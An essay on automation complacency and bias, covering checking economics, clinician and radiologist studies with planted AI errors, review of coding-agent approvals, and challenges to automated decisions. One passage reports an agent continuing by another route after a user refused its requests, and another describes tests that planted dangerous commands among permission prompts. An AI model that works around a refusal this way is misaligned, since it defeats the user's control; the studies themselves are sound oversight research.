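In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. A person monitoring several things cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed error proves complacency only if the operator checked less often than was optimal. Defining complacency as checking less than the error rate and the stakes warrant sets the same standard, so applying that definition requires calculating how much checking is optimal.

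Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, q the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if nobody corrects it, and c the cost of the check. On average a check saves p × q × L, so it pays when

p × q × L > c

Suppose that checking a form takes £10 of an officer's time and catches 80% of errors, and that a wrongful refusal causes a loss of £5,000. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × £5,000, or £40, so the officer should check. If only 0.1% are wrong, a check saves £4, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is an error rate of 0.25%, or one recommendation in 400. An officer who signs everything unread is complacent if the error rate is above this, but not if it is below, even if he eventually signs a disastrous mistake.

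The officer rarely knows p, though, and a run of checks that finds no errors is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it feels. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and his checks find 80% of the errors, he still has about a 9% chance of finding nothing in 300 checks. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even point, he would need about 1,500 checks in a row without finding an error. Recommendations he signed without reading don't count. Early checks are more useful than the formula implies because each one also helps him estimate p.

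This partly justifies how people in the flight simulator behaved. Those whose routine kept changing in reliability had reason to keep checking how good it was, while those with a constant routine had less to learn. But it doesn't explain why people neglected a routine that always missed 44% of malfunctions. Such a routine deserves more checking than one that misses 44% for ten minutes and 12.5% for the next ten, yet people caught a smaller share of failures when reliability was constant. That is hard to reconcile with an optimal division of attention, though the evidence is indirect because it concerns what participants caught, not how often they looked.

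An average error rate can also mislead. Suppose the software gets 0.1% of claims wrong overall, but misreads 4% of handwritten forms, which make up one form in 50, and only 0.02% of typed ones. Checking a handwritten form then saves £160 on average, and checking a typed form saves 80p. An officer who opens only the handwritten forms checks 2% of her cases and is doing her job well, but a manager who counted opened forms would rank her below a colleague who opened every tenth form at random. Her reliance on the software is calibrated, which is possible only if she can tell which cases are risky.

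Sometimes an operator cannot usefully check a system's output. Janhonen and colleagues describe medical software so complex that no clinician could assess the factors behind its recommendation in the time available. If a check finds one error in ten instead of eight in ten, then at an error rate of 1% it saves £5 and still costs £10. A clinician who accepts the recommendation is not complacent by this standard, but nobody is supervising the software. Janhonen and colleagues call this "decision substitution" presented as decision support. Telling the clinician to be more vigilant would waste her time. The hospital needs to either give her something she can check or stop treating her signature as a safeguard.

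### Whose loss counts

So far L has included everyone's losses. Suppose the claimant, who misses months of payments and goes into debt, bears £4,500 of the £5,000, and the office, which has to handle the complaint and reassess the claim, bears £500. An office that looks only at its own budget will set L at £500.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Average saving per £10 check, everyone's losses | Average saving per £10 check, the office's losses only |
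|---|---|---|
| 5% | £200 | £20 |
| 1% | £40 | £4 |
| 0.1% | £4 | £0.40 |

At an error rate of 1%, the office should check every claim, but it would lose money by doing so. Over 10,000 claims, opening every form would cost £100,000 and prevent 80 wrongful refusals, which would otherwise cause £400,000 of losses. Only £40,000 of that saving would go to the office, leaving it £60,000 worse off. The office breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%, ten times the true break-even rate of 0.25%. Between those rates, its managers can defend not checking with arithmetic that is correct except that their value of L includes only the office's own losses.

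For the individual officer, checking may mean a late lunch or a missed target, while signing a wrong refusal may have no consequences for him at all. We therefore can't use Moray and Inagaki's standard to judge whether somebody is complacent until we decide whose interests to count. A public office should count the claimant's interests, and by that measure an officer can act rationally for himself and his employer and still check too little.

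*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models a similar problem one step earlier, when an organisation decides how much checking ability to maintain among its staff. In the paper's numerical illustration, an automated checker is unavailable 20% of the time. The organisation invests nothing in its staff's checking ability unless it bears at least 6.1% of the harm from missed errors, or 3.4% if the outages come in long stretches. These percentages depend on the values chosen for the illustration, but more generally, an organisation that can pass most of the harm to others has little reason to keep people who could prevent it.

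Even an organisation that bears all of the harm may let its staff lose skill. In the illustration, an organisation with the best automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and it does not find routine practice worth paying for. When the checker first fails, its staff detect 21.5% of errors, whereas they would have detected 75% if the checker had been less informative. Gan and Gan note that low reserves need not reflect complacency, since the managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it. An organisation might reasonably want a minimum anyway. In the illustration, ensuring that staff could always detect at least half of errors would add about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker.

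Both q and L can change in the cases that matter most. Mitchell and colleagues argue that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and situations that call for deep familiarity, where oversight is most critical. An officer may be good at catching misread numbers but poor at recognising claimants in danger, because he sees so few of them. If he could check such cases well, the formula would justify checking many of them, so the better response to a low q here is to train him.

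### A label or an explanation?

A more radical criticism is that complacency explains nothing. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) use it as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that researchers have adopted without making it scientific. They argue that such notions replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that nobody can falsify them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Suppose an investigator concludes that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the investigator has just described the event twice. Dekker and Hollnagel would prefer researchers to study how people perform and make fewer inferences about states of mind.

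Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, later made the same charge against Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which links complacency to a loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them). He borrows the psychologist John Flach's argument that the reasoning is circular, since people say an operator lost awareness because he was complacent and then cite the lost awareness as evidence of complacency. Dekker worries more about blame. He describes a prosecution in which lawyers argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. In hindsight, one can always find something the operator did not know. If investigators then attribute that gap to his attitude, they may never examine the equipment or the workload.

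In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the general charge by defending three of the disputed concepts: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They cited a large body of experiments on each, and argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and self-reports and can distinguish them from task performance. Complacency is not one of the three, so their defence applies to it only by extension.

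The extension works if someone measures whether people check separately from whether they catch errors. Suppose the office's log shows that the officer opened two of the forty files he signed that morning, and that the misread form was not one of the two. "He missed the error because he did not look" is then an explanation that the log could have contradicted, by showing that he had the form open for five minutes. Whether he should have looked is a separate question that depends on the error rate and the stakes. The 1993 experiment is still partly circular, because its measure of complacency was the failures that people missed.

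*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) offers a possible mechanism for complacency. It describes a computer simulation of a human operator, built from simple connected units. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of varying reliability, more complex tasks, and handing control back to the operator from time to time. A mechanism explains more than the label "complacency" does, but the model was designed to account for these findings, which were already established. Successfully predicting something new would have been stronger evidence.

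Dekker also writes that Moray and Inagaki have shown complacency to be, "in a word, nonsense". Their objection is that calling an operator complacent requires proof. Such proof is sometimes available, so the objection doesn't support so strong a verdict. For example, an officer who opens no forms when 1% of recommendations are wrong and a check costs £10 is checking too little. Dekker's argument about blame is stronger. Managers set the officer's targets and choose what the screen shows him, so they largely determine both c and q. The log used to prove that he didn't check may also record that he had six minutes for each claim.

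### Not looking, and deferring anyway

Failing to check is only one reason people follow bad recommendations. In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1992), which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots dealing with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots followed the advice, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake.

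These pilots made a commission error. A pilot would make an omission error by relying on the autopilot's alerts and, hearing none, missing a drift from the assigned altitude that checking the altimeter against the flight plan would have revealed. In a later study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

A pilot in the engine-fire simulation could have shut down the wrong engine for two different reasons. He might never have looked at the other indicators. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias, where the operator follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. Or he might have seen that the indicators pointed to the other engine and followed the checklist anyway. They call this strong automation bias, where the operator considers the contrary evidence and still defers to the system.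 The three-quarters of pilots who complied could include both kinds, and the number of wrong shutdowns doesn't show how many there were of each.

Both kinds of bias can also produce omission errors. The benefits officer who closes an unflagged case despite the social worker's note shows weak bias if he never opened the file, and strong bias if he read the note but reasoned that the software would have flagged a real danger. Someone may also look at the evidence without taking it in, which falls between the two. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that there was little research on whether people who make commission errors give contrary evidence too little weight or neglect it altogether.

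Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that weak bias overlaps heavily with complacency. Their example is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no advice. One reason given for the commission errors is that students looked up less of the information that could have shown them the advice was wrong.

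Evidence on strong automation bias comes from Rosbach and colleagues (2025), who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

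However, an expert who changes her mind after seeing the AI's answer may be behaving sensibly. If she was unsure of her own estimate and the AI has usually been right, its answer is evidence. The experiment did not control for how confident the experts were, and trials in which doctors receive wrong advice from language models have the same problem. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that self-confidence is irrelevant, because trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and we can judge that by whether relying on it led to correct decisions.

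That reply is only partly convincing. Results over many cases do show whether people trust a system too much. But a single bad result doesn't prove bias, just as a single missed failure doesn't prove complacency, and the difference between 38 harmful switches and 29 helpful ones is small. Their other argument, which uses a hypothetical loan officer, is better. The officer judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, though without much confidence, but the AI rates the applicant as high risk. He knows that the AI's data underrepresent people with this kind of income, but he ignores this specific reason for distrust and defers because the system is usually accurate. His reasoning is poor whether or not the applicant later repays, so it can be called biased before the result is known.

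Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to isolating deference. Participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from a human expert. Participants had no record of the AI's accuracy, though they may have had some reason to think an AI would be good at such predictions.

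People can also follow a system they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software predicted behaviour reliably, but preferred to use it because it reduced their own professional risk. This is deference without automation bias, and teaching them about the software's limits would change little because they already know them. Jovchevski and colleagues also do not attribute automation bias to operators whose workload makes verification unreasonable. They regard weak automation bias in high-stakes work as a form of negligence, which is a fair charge only if the operator could reasonably have checked the output.

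### Checking too much

Nearly all of the research on overtrust that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss leaves out the opposite error, under-reliance, which means relying on a system less than its reliability justifies. Parasuraman and Riley called it "disuse" in 1997. Later researchers have studied a version of it as "algorithm aversion", in which people reject the advice of an algorithm that outperforms them after seeing it make mistakes.

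False alarms are a common reason people ignore warning systems. Suppose a real danger exists in one case in 1,000, and a system detects every one but also goes off in 5% of safe cases. Staff will get about 50 false alarms for every true one. They will probably start to ignore the alarms, which is hard to call irrational when 98% of them are false. The designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger was.

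The simple formula leaves out the errors that checking can introduce. An officer may misunderstand a form and overturn a correct recommendation. Suppose this happens in 1% of the correct cases he checks and costs £5,000 each time. If the system's error rate is 1%, a check prevents an average of £40 in losses but causes almost £50 in new ones, not counting the officer's time. The office would do better to accept the recommendations unchecked until its officers made fewer such mistakes.

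*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a related result for people who combine their own judgement with an AI's. The person and the AI often draw on the same evidence. If a doctor and a program read the same scan, for example, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests. A person who ignores this overlap counts some of the evidence twice. In the model, once the AI is capable enough, it does better alone than such a person does with its advice. With severe overlap, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the person. With moderate overlap, the AI has to be better by some margin. A person in the model who allowed for the overlap correctly would always improve on the AI alone, by adding only information the AI lacked. The case for leaving people out therefore depends on how they use the advice as well as how good the AI is.

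## Do trained professionals still accept wrong advice from recent AI systems?

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether years of professional training protect people from a system's mistakes. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

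| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, radiologists rated the images about equally well regardless of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to rate an image correctly, but they still misrated over half of the images. Beginners were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated the danger in an image.

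The experiment used no real AI. As Sánchez points out, it shows how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to an AI, not how they work with an actual product. It also compares good suggestions with bad ones and gives no figure for the same radiologists working alone, so part of the fall may come from losing helpful suggestions.

A smaller experiment, published in July 2026, used a commercial AI tool and did measure unaided performance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham asked 10 readers to interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool marking suspicious areas. Of the 14 cancer cases that the tool missed, the median reader caught 71% alone and 39% with the tool. The additional misses were omission errors, because the absence of marks misled the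 readers.

False alarms did less damage. On the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. The tool showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. But everyone used the tool in the second round, so readers may have become more reluctant by then to call women back for tests, which would also have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women.

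The Nottingham team tracked the readers' eyes, which hints at whether they failed to look (weak automation bias) or looked and deferred anyway (strong automation bias). On the cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it, and their fixations were slightly shorter with the tool. Changes this small could explain a 32-point fall only if the lost fixations were the ones that would have revealed the tumour. It seems at least as likely that some readers saw the tumour and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

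### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

A chatbot gives a doctor written reasoning along with an answer, which could make its errors easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

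In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. Half the physicians had access to GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, while the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. The trial measured how doctors respond to an error rather than how often they would meet one, so it matters less that newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o.

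Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The group with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group with error-free advice.

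These averages understate how much the errors hurt the physicians who read them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and half of the flawed group's cases came with sound recommendations. If the errors hurt only the physicians who read them, and only in the three cases that contained them, those physicians lost around 40 points in those cases. This estimate is rough, partly because a physician who noticed one error may have stopped trusting the sound recommendations too.

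In the trial, wrong advice still lowered the scores of physicians who had completed 20 hours of training. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether physicians without it would have lost more points.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source, so the result is not necessarily evidence of automation bias. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also find it hard to disregard.

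To settle this, researchers would need a group of physicians who received the same errors, in the same words, as advice from a colleague. If that group lost as many points as the physicians advised by AI, the AI label made no difference. If it lost fewer, physicians were deferring more to the AI than to a colleague. A group with no advice would also be useful, because Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice with good advice, so we don't know whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. They may have done better, since they had sound recommendations for three of their six cases.

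*Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on reading X-rays, included something close to the missing group. Radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine received accurate or inaccurate advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human. The radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. The supposed source made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not make it affect their diagnoses any less.

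That result favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but other experiments have found that the source matters. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials but only correct advice, found that physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. The cooperation experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues also found that people deferred more to an AI than to a human expert. None of these experiments used a chatbot's long, fluent explanations, so researchers still need to run the trial with the advice labelled as a colleague's.

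A physician can show automation bias towards a chatbot even if she would have deferred to a colleague just as readily. But Qazi and colleagues graded what physicians wrote down, and those grades don't show whether the physicians weighed the evidence and were misled or let the chatbot decide.

The dispute matters to a hospital mainly because it affects the choice of remedy. If doctors trust AI more than they should, teaching them about its limits may help. If confident wrong advice misleads them whatever its source, the hospital has to stop more errors from reaching them or make the advice easier to check. A chatbot can repeat the same mistake to every doctor who asks, whereas a mistaken colleague usually advises only a few.

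### Telling good advice from bad

Doctors who ignored AI would avoid its errors but lose its help, which can be considerable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with 70.8% accuracy without a language model and 82.6% with one. They changed wrong answers to right ones nearly five times as often as they changed right answers to wrong ones.

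Citations strongly affected which advice the physicians followed. When they disagreed with the model and its answer had no supporting citation, they adopted 34% of its correct recommendations and resisted 92% of its incorrect ones. When the answer had a supporting citation, they adopted 77% of the correct recommendations but resisted just 35% of the incorrect ones. Some of this trust was reasonable, because answers with supporting citations were more likely to be right. But the physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to accept the answer rather than as a convenient way to check it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which other users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

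People sometimes accept recommendations they doubt. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. People may accept a recommendation they doubt because it seems plausible enough or is too hard to verify independently. The pilot study contrasts its result with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists were much more cautious, relying mostly on their own judgement and following correct AI advice more than incorrect advice.

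In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested whether warning signals could help. They asked 72 AI-trained physicians to evaluate six cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time both groups could see the flawed recommendations, but only one group got help in spotting the errors. That group saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The signal showed the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

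The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. This figure averages all six cases and does not show how the signals affected physicians when the advice was right. Green signals might have encouraged them to accept sound recommendations they would otherwise have doubted. If mistaken red signals instead led them to reject correct diagnoses, the gain on the three flawed cases must have been larger than 7.6 points.

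The physicians may also have scored higher without becoming more vigilant. The traffic light gave them the opinion of three other models, and they may have deferred to it just as they would have deferred to ChatGPT. Deferring to the light is still useful if it is reliable. But the other models had a good chance of noticing errors that researchers had inserted by hand. If ChatGPT makes a mistake because medical texts are misleading on some point, models trained on similar texts may make the same mistake, and the light will be green. Since the physicians received both signals together, the trial also can't separate the benefit of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

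### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents that edit files and run commands often ask programmers for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. This is weak evidence of complacency, because most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, and a programmer who read each one carefully might approve just as many. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

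Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, without telling them which behaviour the study measured. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

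The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own projects, because a disaster in the test environment would have no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review these requests badly. The low stakes don't easily explain the decline from 17% to 5%, because they stayed the same throughout the session. Fatigue or habit could explain it, but so could differences between testers, if those who clicked through fastest also reached the most requests.

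Some requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let agents act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The user would have to open the script to see the danger, which takes much longer than reading the request and makes checking every request less worthwhile.

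Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the intended limit. People who have this experience may come to see the requests more as interruptions than as a means of control.

### More approvals as reviewers gain experience

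*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from AI agents on real projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved the changes in 27.9% of the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% of the latest tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects declined, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

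Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, struggled with a growing backlog, or fallen into the habit of approving. The researchers favour a combination of habit and workload, mainly because the reviewers who began approving more also tended to comment less. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

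This argument relies too much on comments as a measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code. Reviewers comment mostly when they find something to improve, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if they read every line. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. They tried to separate the effect of reviewers' experience from that of the passage of time, and experience appeared to matter more. But the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience as the months pass.

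### Complacency or a different way of monitoring?

Experienced users of Claude Code also approve fewer actions one by one, but Anthropic interprets this more favourably. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before it stops or the user steps in. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

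Supervising an agent without reading every request can be sensible if mistakes are rare and easy to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. Software is also unusually easy to check afterwards, since a programmer can run it and see whether it works.

People who delegate more do not seem to be less competent. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the agent took about 12 actions per instruction from users who seemed expert in the task, compared with five for novices. Sessions with expert users also succeeded more often. A model judged both expertise and success from transcripts, so the figures are approximate, but they aren't evidence that long stretches without approval mainly reflect carelessness. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the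 decisions about how to carry out the plan, which is consistent with their being more willing to reject plans than individual commands.

However, the higher rate of interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing its next request, but those who have turned on automatic approval have to interrupt it. The rate could therefore rise even if users paid less attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. In the company's classification, 32% of interruptions were to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves.

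Checking an agent's plan instead of its individual actions has a weakness too, because even a careful reader can miss a deletion that the plan did not mention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. Many developers would not discover the deletion from a record of the agent's actions either, because only 20% of those in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited such actions. The same study proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that developers who watch an agent and interrupt it read its approval requests less closely.

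Users who let an agent's actions be approved automatically are still monitoring it, rather than being complacent, if they would catch a harmful action in time. Researchers could test this by planting a harmful action in an automatically approved session, using a safe copy of the project, and recording which users stop the agent. Even an attentive user might not stop a command that deletes a database in a second. When an action is both quick and irreversible, watching the agent can't replace approving the action beforehand, however experienced the user is.

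### Months of use and a day without the system

None of these studies measured how well the same professionals caught errors after months of working with a system. Yu and colleagues followed reviewers for months and recorded what they approved, but not which faults they missed. In the chatbot trials, researchers planted errors in half of the recommendations available to some physicians. Seeing that many errors may make physicians suspicious within the hour, whereas months of correct answers might lead them to stop checking. The trials could therefore underestimate how often doctors accept a rare error in practice, even though errors were far more common in the trials than they would be in practice.

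The researchers also did not test whether people became worse at working alone after getting used to the system. The Nottingham readers and the 46 physicians worked unaided for comparison, but nobody retested them after a long period of use.

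## What does a person need in order to challenge an automated decision?

When an operator misses a system's mistake, the affected person may be the only one left who can notice it. She often knows the facts of her case better than anyone at the organisation, but she still has to find out what went wrong and get someone to correct it.

This example of a mortgage refusal is adapted from Huang and Grote, with invented figures. Aisha earns £3,000 a month and pays £1,080 of it, or 36%, towards her debts. The bank's system refuses applicants who pay more than 40%. The bank's file still lists a £300-a-month car loan that she paid off last year, so the system calculates her share as 46% and refuses her.

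The bank might respond that the model has been right about 95% of borrowers and that outside auditors found no bias. Huang and Grote call this justification, which concerns whether an organisation should be using the model. Specialists establish it by testing the model's record, and the public can reasonably ask for assurance that they have done so. But Aisha could accept all this, and the model could still be wrong about her.

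The bank might instead offer Aisha recourse by telling her that it would have approved her with a deposit £8,000 larger. This could be true, and useful to someone whose file is correct, but Aisha would spend a year or two saving to make up for a debt she doesn't owe.

To contest the refusal, she has to learn that the car loan is on her file, prove that she paid it off, and get the bank to decide again using the right figure. Recourse deals with things an applicant can change, such as her savings, whereas grounds for a challenge often concern things she cannot change, such as her race or age, or things that were never true. Huang and Grote conclude that a single explanation can't be expected to serve both recourse and a challenge.

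Recourse is also cooperative, whereas a challenge is adversarial. The bank may lose money or face legal claims if Aisha finds its mistake, so it has a reason to choose an explanation that is accurate but does the bank no harm. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. The letter about the deposit would be a good example, even if nobody at the bank meant to hide anything.

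### From refusal to reversal

The idea that people need a workable way to challenge automated decisions is older than most of today's systems. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) examined American public bodies whose software had begun to decide cases about benefits, child support and air travel. The law already required agencies to give people notice and a hearing, but Citron argued that automation was making both much less useful. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) extended the argument to scoring systems and called for meaningful opportunities to challenge decisions based on wrong scores.

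A person can challenge an automated decision only if they know that it was made and that a system had a part in it. If Aisha believes that a loan officer rejected her application on his own judgement, she will argue about that judgement and may never ask to see the data. Citron describes people whom agencies wrongly recorded as owing child support and never notified. A state could then win a judgment in their absence, take money from their wages and revoke their driving licences. Sending more letters doesn't necessarily help. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices in six months about its benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

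She then needs grounds, meaning a specific reason to think the decision is wrong. Colorado's benefits software kept no record of the facts and rules behind each result, so even the agency's staff could not check a case for errors. Citron imagines a woman who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. The system does not count her as homeless. A caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, or the programmers may have got the rule wrong, since they changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code. The woman would need a different argument for each error, and she has no way of finding out which one occurred.

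A person with grounds for a challenge also needs somebody to hear it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) points out that a challenge often takes legal, technical and organisational resources that many affected people lack, and recommends standard appeal templates and accessible auditing tools. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks for simple filing, clear rules about who may appeal, and support for those who do. These administrative details matter because a form that takes a weekend to complete will put off many people with a good case.

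The reviewer also needs the skill to judge the case, the time to do it and the power to reverse the decision. A reviewer who can't assess a mortgage application without the system's score will probably confirm the score. Citron warned that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer is right. The usual rules against biased judges offer little protection against this, because courts mostly look for a personal connection with one of the parties. Abiri adds that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model where the decision depends on it. The reviewer's skill may make no difference if she can only pass comments back to the department that made the decision.

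Relief also has to come before the harm is done. If the bank takes four months to admit its mistake, Aisha may get an apology after the house has been sold to someone else. Abiri therefore wants short, published deadlines, and argues that an organisation's silence should not count as a denial. Delay is a particular problem because the organisation usually loses nothing by delaying.

A wrongly refused applicant must get through all five steps, so the success rates multiply. If 80% of those who reach each step succeed at it, only 33% (0.8⁵) get relief in time. Making one step perfect raises this to 41%. If one step stops everyone, nobody gets relief. An organisation can therefore have excellent reviewers and still leave nearly all of its mistakes in place, because hardly any wrongly refused applicants reach a reviewer.

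Even if Aisha's challenge succeeds completely, the fault that harmed her may still affect other people. Perhaps the bank's software fails to remove any car loan that a customer repays early. American courts weigh the cost of an extra procedure against its likely benefit, and paying an expert to examine a program looks too expensive for one person's claim. Citron thought the benefit to other people changed this calculation, because once the expert has found the fault and programmers have fixed it, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. Suppose the investigation costs £50,000 and each wrong refusal costs an applicant £4,000. That is too much to spend for Aisha alone, but well worth it if the same fault affects 500 people, whose losses would total £2 million.

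The argument works only for faults that recur. If a clerk mistyped one number, the investigation helps only one person. The argument also fit the software of 2008 better, because programmers had written the rules and could correct a wrong one. A model trained on data has no such rule to correct, so the bank may have to fix the data or retrain the model. People in the same position can also act together. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* argues that harms such as discrimination are inherently collective, and that class actions and joint campaigns let people pool resources against problems they could hardly tackle alone.

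### Why common explanations give weak grounds

Many proposals rely on explanations to give people grounds for a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard kinds of explanation provide much less than people assume. The researchers judge each decision by the organisation's own aims, so an applicant challenging a bank's decision does not have to persuade the bank to adopt different aims.

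Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. Let x be the true facts about her of the kinds that the bank considers, and p(x) the probability that someone with those facts repays. The bank wants to lend when this probability is above some threshold, τ. It doesn't know p or x for certain, so it uses a model's estimate, p̂, and the facts on its file, x̃. Three rules can then give different answers:

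- Lend if she would in fact repay: y = 1
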